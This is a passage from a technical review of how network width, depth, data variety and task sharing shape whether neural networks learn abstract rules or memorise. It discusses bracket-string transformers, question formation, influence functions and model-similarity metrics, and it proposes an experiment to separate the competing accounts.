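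The main experiments used four layers, and networks with one and ten layers showed the same pattern. Deeper networks learned faster but still failed at recall when data diversity was very low. Extra depth did slowly improve how well they put facts in the right positions. All three depths used the same learning rate, so stronger feature learning may account for some of the extra speed.

Behnia and colleagues traced the failure partly to the features the network had learned. When a network had learned from low-diversity data, retraining only its final layer on varied data barely helped. Features learned from varied data worked with a final layer trained on low-diversity data, but they deteriorated when they were also trained further on that low-diversity data.

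### Why shared variables produce abstract features

The tasks so far favoured learning a general procedure or fact. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied how learning many tasks affects a network's features. They started with five hidden variables, comparable to the colour and shape of a berry, and scrambled them into an input whose units responded to particular combinations. A network then learned $P$ tasks at once from this input. In each task, it had to classify examples by which side of a random straight boundary they fell on in the space of hidden variables.

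To measure abstraction, the researchers trained a linear classifier on a new task, using the last hidden layer's activity for examples from one half of the space, and tested it on the other half. This resembles the transfer problem that the abstraction score describes. When the network was trained on one task, the layer kept little except the answer to that task. With eight tasks, the classifier was more than 90% accurate on the unseen half. A stricter test, predicting a hidden variable's value instead of its sign, reached an $r^2$ of 0.8 with nine tasks.

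Their explanation starts from the loss for one example. Let $x$ be the five hidden variables, $r(x)$ the hidden layer's activity, $W$ the output weights, and $A$ a table with one row for each task's boundary. In a simplified version of the network, the loss is

$$\frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{P}\big[\operatorname{sign}(Ax) - W r(x)\big]_i^2 .$$

To make this small, the hidden layer has to represent the answers to all the tasks so that linear weights can extract them. A hundred unrelated answers would need a hundred directions, but these all depend on the same five variables. If the boundaries pass through the centre and are oriented evenly in all directions, about 70% of the variation in a large set of answers lies along five directions, one for each variable, and the rest is spread thinly over many others. Training amplifies the strong shared directions, so the layer's activity has roughly $\min(P,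 D)$ main dimensions, where $D$ is the number of hidden variables.

The argument depends on the tasks sharing variables. Johnston and Fusi also divided the space into a grid and gave each cell a random label in each task, so the answer to one task was little help in predicting the answer to another. Networks trained only on these tasks did not develop strongly abstract features, and finer grids made the features less abstract. Networks trained on 15 straight-boundary tasks together with 45 grid tasks still developed strongly abstract features, because the straight-boundary tasks all reinforced the same few directions.

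*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) extends the finding about abstract features to recurrent networks, which process their input over time. A decoder trained on part of the space of two hidden variables recovered them almost as well in the rest of the space, with a median $r^2$ of 0.96 there and 0.97 in the part it was trained on. In transformers, abstract features appeared once the number of tasks matched the number of hidden variables.

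Huh and colleagues make a more general claim, the *multitask scaling hypothesis*. Any representation that can solve ten tasks can also solve the first five, so adding tasks can only shrink the set of suitable representations or leave it unchanged. They treat each training example as a further constraint, and predicting the next word of varied text as many tasks at once. On this view, models trained on more tasks should become more alike because fewer representations suit all the tasks.

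The hypothesis does not determine which representations remain. The grid tasks also constrain a network heavily, but learning them made its features less abstract. To predict abstract features, we must also assume that the tasks depend on a few common variables. That is plausible for tasks about the same physical world, though Huh and colleagues accept that systems built for a single purpose may do better with shortcuts.

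### Growing the network but not the data

None of these accounts predicts that a larger network trained on the same data will be more general, and two suggest the opposite. Raventós and colleagues' small transformer, with 4 layers and a width of 64, had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Their main transformer, with 8 layers and a width of 128, had a threshold about eight times as high. With 8,192 training tasks, extra prompts should therefore push the small network towards solving new tasks and the larger one towards recalling old ones. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, but widening the main network did not, so the effect may stop beyond some size.

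Wurgaft and colleagues saw the same tendency when they widened the feed-forward layers of their transformers. Wider networks recalled more, and the fitted exponent $\beta$, which sets how strongly complexity counts against a strategy, fell exponentially with width. Larger networks therefore had a weaker simplicity bias, contrary to the simplicity bias hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. The evidence comes from small networks and a constant fitted to their behaviour, so it doesn't show how far the trend continues.

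The other accounts predict that network size has little effect on the final solution. Cagnetta and Christensen's formula depends on the numbers of topics, words and documents but not on network size, provided that the network can represent both strategies. Johnston and Fusi found that width and depth had only minor effects on abstraction, as expected if the shared structure of the tasks determines abstraction. Under the multitask hypothesis, extra units add no constraints, so any effect of size has to come from the separate capacity and simplicity hypotheses.

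If the data grows along with the network, the added data may bring new tasks or only more examples of old ones. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks, which makes it hard to tell whether a language model's training data is above or below such a threshold.

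## Small transformers on ambiguous bracket strings

Even varied training data can't distinguish between two rules if every example fits both. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on bracket strings that all fit two rules, then tested which rule each network had learned.

Under the *counting rule*, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the *nesting rule*, each closing bracket must also have an earlier opening bracket to pair with. We can check this by reading the string from left to right, adding 1 to a count at each opening bracket and subtracting 1 at each closing one. The string is nested if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero.

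| String | Running count | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | valid | valid | training |
| `((()` | 1, 2, 3, 2 | invalid | invalid | training |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | valid | invalid | test |

Every string that is valid under the nesting rule is also valid under the counting rule, so the test strings, on which the two rules disagree, are valid only under the counting rule. A network that classifies them all as valid is following the counting rule, and one that classifies them all as invalid is following the nesting rule.

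The networks trained on a million strings of up to 40 brackets (200,000 different strings, five times each). The researchers varied the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of *attention heads* per layer (two or four, each computing its own attention matrix), and the weight decay (0, 0.001 or 0.01). They trained 15 networks for each combination of settings, using different starting weights and orders of the training strings. All 270 networks correctly classified at least 99% of new strings like those in training.

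### Which rule the networks learned

| Layers | Counting rule on every test string | Nesting rule on at least 90% | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 72 |

The one-layer networks never learned the nesting rule. The two-layer networks tended towards it, and only 2% of them followed the counting rule on more than 80% of test strings. The three-layer networks varied widely, and the largest cluster, of 20 networks, followed the counting rule on almost every test string. Only three of the 270 networks followed the nesting rule on every test string, so most of those that favoured it had learned an approximation.

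One layer may be too few for the nesting rule. A network can apply the counting rule by adding up the whole string once and checking whether the total is zero. For the nesting rule, it can use one layer to compute the running count at each position and a second to look for a negative count. Li and colleagues found attention heads that separated the positions with negative counts from the rest, but never in a first layer. Among the two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on most test strings. But the heads did not always help, since some of these networks followed the nesting rule more closely when the researchers forced all heads to attend evenly.

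Weight decay also affected which rule the networks learned, pushing two-layer networks towards the nesting rule and one- and three-layer networks towards the counting rule. Without weight decay, 18 of the 30 one-layer networks used a cruder rule on the test strings, calling a string valid if it began with an opening bracket. This rule would have failed on the training strings, so Li and colleagues suggest that it was left over from early training and that weight decay normally removes it.

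The number of heads had no significant effect at any depth. Li and colleagues call this number "width", but all their networks represented each position with 64 numbers, which four heads divided into smaller groups than two did. The number of weights didn't change either, so the result doesn't show whether wider layers would favour a different rule. The comparison could also miss a modest effect, since it had 45 networks with each number of heads at each depth. If 30% of one group and 45% of the other had learned the nesting rule, the gap would be only about 1.5 times its standard error.

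In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) added heads of a fixed size, so more heads made the network larger. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. One-layer networks were perfect on familiar lengths but failed on the longer numbers, however many heads they had. Deeper networks either mostly succeeded or mostly failed, depending on the random seed, and the proportion that succeeded rose with more heads or layers. Width can therefore matter once a network is deep enough for the task.

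### Word order or grammatical structure

The bracket study follows a longer series of tests on English-like sentences. In the best-known one, a network turns statements into questions, so "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" becomes "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" The network could follow a word-order rule and move the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "will" or "can"), or follow a structural rule and move the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules move "will" here, but they give different questions for "The dog that can swim will chase the cat". The word-order rule gives "Can the dog that swim will chase the cat?", while the structural rule gives the correct "Will the dog that can swim chase the cat?"

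Linguists have long debated how children learn the structural rule. According to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), sentences that would distinguish it from the word-order rule make up less than 0.1% of the speech that children hear. Studies from 2021 and 2022 reported that transformers not pretrained on natural text learned the word-order rule, but Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that those experiments had stopped training too early. Their own transformers fitted the training data quickly and moved to the structural rule much later. Li and colleagues saw the same delay in many of the bracket networks that learned the nesting rule.

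Murty and colleagues trained networks of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, with ten random seeds for each depth, and counted how many got more than 80% of the unfamiliar sentences right. They did this both for question formation and for a task where the verb had to agree with its subject. Most networks of intermediate depth succeeded, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did. The most successful depth was also the one at which a tree of nested phrases best approximated the network's internal computation. The size of the weights grew during training at every depth and did not predict success.

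#### Depth against width

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, compared depth with width. They took versions of T5, a transformer from Google, that differed in one dimension at a time and had already trained on about 34 billion words of web text. They then trained them further on ambiguous examples of two tasks, forming questions and turning active sentences into passive ones. Accuracy on unfamiliar sentences rose most steeply with the number of weights when the extra weights came from more layers. The slope was 0.70 for layers, 0.25 for wider feed-forward blocks and 0.13 for a larger hidden representation.

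The effects of depth and width look more similar in their second experiment, in which they trained smaller T5-style models from scratch on 5 million words of speech to children or 10 million words of Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar questions that began with the correct auxiliary. The models with larger hidden representations also had wider feed-forward blocks and usually more attention heads.

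| Layers | Hidden size | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 512 | 49 | 8 |
| 4 | 512 | 58 | 35 |
| 8 | 512 | 73 | 46 |
| 16 | 512 | 70 | 48 |
| 8 | 256 | 62 | 7 |
| 8 | 384 | 68 | 35 |
| 8 | 768 | 61 | 45 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 57 | 26 |

Going from 2 layers to 8 helped, but going to 16 made little further difference. Increasing the hidden size helped up to 512 and then hurt. Mueller and Linzen trained each model from scratch only once and repeated only the later training on questions, so chance variation in the first stage may explain some of these differences.

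Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, kept the number of weights fixed by narrowing the feed-forward blocks as they added layers. In forming passives, the deepest models beat the shallowest at all three sizes, from 41 million to 374 million weights, although accuracy at the largest size did not rise steadily with depth. On average across four tasks, deeper models did better even than shallower ones that predicted ordinary text equally well. Most of the benefit came from the first few layers.

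#### How ambiguous the English data were

The English tests were less ambiguous than the bracket test. The standard dataset for question formation also trains networks to copy statements, some of which have a clause in the middle, such as "The dog that can swim will chase the cat". Copying such a sentence doesn't show a network how to turn it into a question, but the words are easier to predict if the network tracks which verb belongs to which noun.

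Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tested how much these sentences matter by training six-layer transformers with 50 random seeds on each version of the data. Without them, no network learned the structural rule for questions, but when all the copied statements had a clause in the middle, the networks strongly favoured it. Variety also mattered, as in the experiments with many tasks. Networks memorized the grammatical structures of the copied statements when there were fewer than five, and reliably learned the general rule when there were at least 50. In between, the same network could swing back and forth between rules during training.

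*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such evidence carries over from one language to another. Small GPT-2-style models first trained on text in one language, with or without sentences that supported the structural rule for matching verbs to subjects. They then trained on English text without such sentences. On the main test, where guessing would score 50%, the evidence raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points when the first language was also English, 1.7 when it was German and 0.5 when it was Japanese. When the two training stages used separate vocabularies, the transfer failed even from English to English. The models had learned something about grammatical structure, but it was tied to particular words.

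### Testing the theories

The bracket experiment used only one hidden size, so it can't test whether features converge as networks widen, as the theory behind μP predicts. The networks were also far from the infinite-width limit, since changing only the initial weights could shift a network's accuracy under the nesting rule by more than 90 percentage points. Changing only the order of the training strings had a similarly large effect.

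Mueller and Linzen did vary the hidden size, and accuracy fell when they increased it from 512 to 1,024. This seems to count against the prediction, but their models trained repeatedly on the same few million words, and repeating data made networks of different widths agree less in the experiments of Vyas and colleagues. The strength of feature learning may also have changed along with width, which would confound the comparison.

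For depth, the prediction depends on which rule counts as simpler. Of the roughly one million bracket strings of length 20, 17.6% are valid under the counting rule and 1.6% under the nesting rule. The nesting rule therefore has lower entropy, and the theorem of Mingard and colleagues about extra ReLU layers suggests that deeper networks should favour it. This fits the change from one layer to two, but not the return towards counting at three. (Their theorem covers fully connected networks, so it applies to transformers only by analogy.)

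The counting rule takes fewer steps to state and compute, so it is simpler by most measures of description length. If depth strengthens a preference for short descriptions, networks should move towards counting as they get deeper. This fits the change from two layers to three. The one-layer networks may be an exception because they can't easily represent the nesting rule. The random Boolean networks of Valle Pérez and colleagues showed a similar change at two hidden layers.

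This combined account is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known. Two opposing effects can explain a peak at any depth, so the account doesn't explain why the peak for brackets comes at two layers. It also fits poorly with the pretrained models of Mueller and Linzen, where more layers favoured the structural rule, unless the evidence in ordinary text outweighed the preference for short rules. The depth law for linear networks doesn't predict a peak, because under that law, adding layers always shifts abstraction in the same direction.

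The peak may instead reflect how hard deep networks are to train. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) tested fully connected networks on a task without ambiguous data. Four of five two-layer networks eventually generalized, but none of the four-layer networks did. Three of five eight-layer networks generalized when they were made wider and given residual connections, normalization and a limit on the size of each gradient. The paper concludes that the effect of depth depends on how stable training is. Li and colleagues used the same learning rate and amount of training for all their networks, so some of the three-layer networks might have learned the nesting rule with different settings or longer training.

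The bracket networks had between 53,000 and 153,000 weights, and the largest had three layers. Language models have many more weights and layers, and they train on text that contains at least some evidence for most grammatical rules. Li and colleagues expect random differences between networks to matter less at larger scale, though not to disappear. Researchers studying brackets can also list the competing rules in advance and build test strings that distinguish them. With natural text, researchers often don't know which other rules fit the data, so they can't easily tell whether a larger model has switched rules or only become more accurate with the same one.

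## Which accounts predict that larger models learn more abstract features

Researchers have looked for indirect signs that larger language models trained on natural text rely on meaning more than on wording. They have measured which training texts shape an answer, which features respond to text in several languages, and how similar different models' internal activity is.

### The observation

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated how much one more copy of a training text $z$ would raise the log-probability that a language model gives to a particular answer. To a first approximation, this *influence* is

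$$\mathcal I(z) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal L(z),$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, $\nabla\mathcal L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the text, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights. Without $H$, this is a dot product of two gradients. It is a close relative of the neural tangent kernel, except that it uses the trained weights instead of the starting ones. A text has high influence if learning from it would make the answer more likely.

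The researchers scanned at least 10 million training texts for most of their experiments, using four models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. For an answer to a word problem about selling clips, the influential text shown in the paper for the smallest model is a legal document about the clips that held up an elevator, while the influential texts for the largest model work through other math problems. For a completed search program with meaningless variable names, the smallest model's example repeats the letters A, B and C, while one of the largest model's top texts is the same algorithm written in Java. The models differed less on simple facts. When they had to name the usual measure of inflation, even the smallest drew on texts that contained the answer.

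In a further test, the researchers took the ten most influential English texts for an English question and answer, then translated the question and answer into Korean and Turkish. The influence of the same English texts on the translated versions was negligible for the smallest model and grew with model size. This partly repeats the first result, because texts that are influential only because they share words with the question and answer will lose that influence when the words change.

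In 2025, Anthropic researchers recorded which features responded to paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. For two versions of the same paragraph in different languages, they divided the number of features that responded to both by the number that responded to either, and they used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. The sharing was greatest in the middle layers, and the gain over the smaller model was most notable for languages with different scripts. In a narrower test, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found features common to a French and a German trigger in 13 of the 27 layers it could compare in an 8-billion-weight model, and in none of 10 layers in a 1-billion-weight model.

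Huh and colleagues cite a related 2021 result by Abdou and colleagues that the distances between colours in language models resemble the distances people perceive, and that the resemblance increases with model size. These models learned only from text.

None of these findings is based on the abstraction score, and they don't all measure the same thing. A model could share many features between languages without encoding each concept along one consistent direction.

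### Doubts about the observation

Grosse and colleagues chose their test answers by hand, covered only part of the training text, and left out the weights of the attention layers. Their method also approximates the effect of a small change near the trained weights, so they expect it to miss large reorganizations during training. Even where the influential texts matched in meaning, a text's influence fell almost to zero if it mentioned the key phrases in the reverse order. One wouldn't expect this if the model had a fully abstract feature for the relation between the phrases.

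#### Does similarity between models still grow after correction?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) challenges the claim that models become more alike as they grow, showing that width and depth can raise a similarity score between models that have nothing in common.

One popular score, linear *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compares the pairwise similarities that two models assign to the same $n$ inputs. If the two models' activity is independent random noise of width $d$, the score should be zero, but it is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 at width 256, 0.5 at width 1,024 and 0.8 at width 4,096. Activity in real networks doesn't vary equally in every direction, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows with width.

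Depth adds to the problem because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two ten-layer models give 100 comparisons, and two 32-layer models give about 1,000. If the scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is weaker.

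Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They scramble which caption goes with which picture, recompute the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, and repeat this many times. The score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed becomes the new zero point $\tau$, and the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.6 with $\tau = 0.5$ becomes 0.2.

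They applied this to 204 pairs of language and image models, following Huh and colleagues' procedure. The table shows the correlation between each score and the language model's ability.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (another comparison of overall shape) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

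Huh and colleagues' main result survives because they measured it with shared nearest neighbours. With ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, chance would give a score of only about 0.01 for a single pair of layers, whatever the width. So better models do share more nearest neighbours with each other. Gröger and colleagues found little evidence that the distances between inputs are also more alike in better models. Two models can give every input the same neighbours and still represent concepts along quite different directions.

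#### Better predictions or a different preference?

Larger models may use more abstract features because they have learned tasks that smaller ones haven't. If an 810-million-weight model can't solve word problems, it is unsurprising that texts about clips affect its answer to a problem about clips more than texts about arithmetic do. The models in these comparisons also didn't fit their data equally well, so the differences between them may not come from implicit bias.

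*Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that larger language models are better at learning "impossible" languages, made by altering ordinary language, for example by shuffling it. Larger models were less sensitive to linguistic structure, but their higher layers encoded more meaning. Greater abstraction in one respect may therefore come with less reliance on grammatical structure. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) tested how a language model used verbs, and its results suggest that the model learned abstract patterns first. The study used one architecture and does not show whether the number of weights matters.

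### What each account predicts

**Lazy training** theory predicts no gain in abstraction from width, because the features stay frozen. Random layers don't add abstraction either, since random weights preserve the similarities between inputs and, by the attenuation law of Yang and colleagues, the nonlinearity can only weaken positive abstraction. Under the NTK parameterization, widening a network should therefore make its features less abstract if training would otherwise have made them more abstract. In the extreme case of infinite width, Yang and Hu's word vectors scored zero on analogies. Extra data lets a lazy network fit more patterns, but with the same features, so if larger language models do form more abstract features, they aren't lazy.

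The μP limit account predicts that abstraction levels off as width grows, because under μP the features themselves converge. The prediction came before the evidence, but the theory doesn't predict whether abstraction rises or falls before it levels off. Accuracy on Yang and Hu's analogies, which test for consistent directions, rose slightly with width towards its value at infinite width. Vyas and colleagues found that narrow networks learn the hard parts of a task more slowly, so the account could also explain a larger rise if abstract features are among the hard parts. A steady rise in abstraction at widths where the networks' outputs already agree would count against the account.

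The depth law for linear networks makes the most specific prediction. Adding layers should bring the abstraction of the last hidden layer closer to that of the targets, whether that raises or lowers it, and width should make no difference. Low rank alone does not predict this.

The law doesn't explain feature sharing between languages very well. Suppose the words "small", "large", "petit" and "grand" each have their own input unit. The direction from "small" to "large" has no units in common with the direction from "petit" to "grand", so the abstraction score of size across languages is 0. If the model also has to predict different words in each language, the score of the targets is 0 as well, and the law predicts 0 at every depth. Real text has some overlap between languages, such as numerals, names and similar surrounding words, which could raise both scores. But the law also predicts that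 abstraction changes in only one direction from layer to layer, whereas Grosse and colleagues found the most abstract patterns in the middle layers, and Anthropic found that sharing between languages peaked there too. This doesn't refute the theory of linear networks, because real language models have attention and nonlinearities, but it does suggest that the theory leaves out something important about language models.

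Huh and colleagues proposed that **simplicity bias strengthens with model size** to explain convergence between models. This account predicts that wider or deeper models will learn more abstract features only if the abstract rule is also the simpler one, and people usually decide which rule is simpler after seeing the result. Storing a concept once instead of once per language seems simple, but so does the counting rule for brackets, which became more common when Li and colleagues went from two layers to three. The direct evidence on width is unfavourable, since random networks' preference for simple functions changed little as they widened, and the simplicity bias that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to their transformers weakened. The account also has trouble explaining the results on impossible languages, unless the rules of those languages happen to be simple by the relevant measure. A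 decisive counterexample would be a wider network that switched to the more complex of two rules that fitted equally well, with feature learning held constant.

The **capacity for memorization** account predicts the opposite of what is observed. If exceptions to a shortcut are rare, a larger network can memorize them and keep the shortcut, as in the reweighted bird experiments. A larger language model should then depend more on individual training texts, but influence scores suggest that it depends less. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a text would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. No text reached 1 in any of the eight cases that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the 52-billion-weight model. In the five cases for which they print scores from both the smallest and largest models, the largest model's example always had the lower score. For a comic answer about Canadian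 politics, the scores were 2.57 for the smallest model and 0.096 for the largest. The scores may not be fully comparable across sizes, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

The capacity account does give one reason to expect larger models to learn more abstract features. A network that is too small to represent an abstract rule cannot learn it, as may have happened with one-layer transformers and nested brackets. This explains why abstraction would increase with size until the network can represent the rule, but it does not explain any increase after that.

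On the description-length account, more data should favour the abstract rule when that rule predicts the training data better than its rivals, until memorizing becomes worthwhile. Marty and colleagues predicted in advance where these switches would occur for coloured digits. For language models, the account can so far explain the trend only after the fact, because researchers haven't measured the description lengths of the competing rules.

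An invented example shows how the accommodation works. Suppose a fact takes 20 bits to describe, and linking one language's words to a shared set of concepts takes 100,000 bits. Storing $F$ facts separately in three languages takes $60F$ bits, while storing them once takes $20F + 300{,}000$, so sharing takes fewer bits above 7,500 facts. Larger models trained on more text learn more facts, so they save more bits by sharing. On a cruder argument about space, a small network should share more than a large one because it has less room for duplicates, but this contradicts Anthropic's finding.

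The task-variety account predicts that features become more abstract when a model learns varied tasks that depend on the same few variables. Johnston and Fusi showed this in small networks. Text in many languages plausibly has this structure, since it describes one world. The account predicts no gain from width or depth. Extra size can even reduce generality: Raventós and colleagues' main transformer needed more tasks than their smaller one before it stopped recalling them. It would be evidence against the account if models trained on equal amounts of varied and narrow text learned equally abstract features.

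| Account | Wider network | Deeper network | More data | Predicted or accommodated? | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy training | no gain, often a loss | no gain | same features | predicted | abstraction that grows with width while features stay frozen |
| μP limit | levels off | levels off with suitable scaling | no prediction | levelling off predicted, earlier rise accommodated | a continued rise after outputs agree |
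| Depth law | no effect | more if targets are more abstract than inputs, otherwise less | faster learning, same end point | predicted in linear networks | a fall with depth when targets are more abstract |
| Stronger simplicity bias | more if the abstract rule is simpler | same as width | no prediction | accommodated | a larger network that prefers the more complex of two equal fits |
| Memorization | less if exceptions are rare | less if capacity grows | no change if the share of exceptions is fixed | opposite predicted | larger networks that drop the shortcut although they could memorize its exceptions |
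| Description length | only if it makes the rule easier to learn | same as width | more if the abstract rule predicts better, until memorizing pays | predicted for digits, accommodated for language | no switch near the calculated amount of data |
| Task variety | no gain, sometimes a loss | no gain, sometimes a loss | more if new tasks share variables | predicted in small tasks | no gain from variety at a fixed amount of data |

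### Why released models can't settle it

Developers usually increase width, depth, data and training length together. Suppose each new model in a family has twice the width, depth and data of the last, and its abstraction score is 0.06 higher. Width or data alone could have caused the whole gain, or more data could have raised the score by 0.10 while extra width lowered it by 0.04. Adding more models scaled the same way would not separate these effects, because the trend shows only their sum.

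Even when models of different sizes are trained on the same text, their width and depth change together, and so does the strength of feature learning unless the developers scale the settings carefully. Larger models also fit the text better, so it is still hard to tell a change in preference from a gain in ability.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A cleaner test would train transformers from scratch and change one quantity at a time. μP would keep the strength of feature learning constant across widths, and a multiplier of $1/L$ on each block would do the same across depths. One series could vary width from 256 to 4,096 at a fixed depth, and another could vary depth from 6 to 96 layers at a fixed width. A third would increase the number of distinct texts while keeping the number of training steps fixed, repeating the smaller datasets as needed. Separate series would vary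 the training time and the number of languages or tasks.

The training data should include a deliberately ambiguous part. For example, invented facts about people could appear only in English, in a corpus that also contains ordinary French. The rules "this English name goes with this English town" and "this person comes from this place" fit these facts equally well. Testing the network on the facts in French would show which rule it had learned. Researchers would also measure the abstraction score in every layer, since comparing only early layers could reverse the apparent effect of depth. To make the score comparable with other measures, they could recompute it after shuffling the word pairs.

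Each network would need to be trained from several random starts, because the bracket networks differed so much from one start to the next. If a full set of series required too much compute, two widths, two depths and two amounts of data would give eight combinations, or 40 runs with five starts each. That is enough to estimate the separate effects of width, depth and data, and to see whether, for example, width matters more when data are plentiful. Comparing the networks both after equal training and at equal loss would help to distinguish what they prefer to learn from what they are able to learn.

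The accounts would then make different predictions. Under the μP limit, the score should flatten as width grows, while a simplicity bias that strengthens with size should keep pushing networks towards the same rule. The depth law would predict the direction of the change from measurements of the inputs and targets taken before training. Description length would predict that networks switch rules at an amount of data calculated from how quickly they learn each rule alone. A second width series under the NTK parameterization would serve as a check, because its features should adapt less to the data as the networks widen.

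Yeom and colleagues found that the best output scale under μP also depends on the amount of data, so a trend at one output scale might vanish at another. Anyone testing for such a trend would have to repeat at least the smaller series at a few output scales and confirm that the internal features changed by similar amounts at every size.
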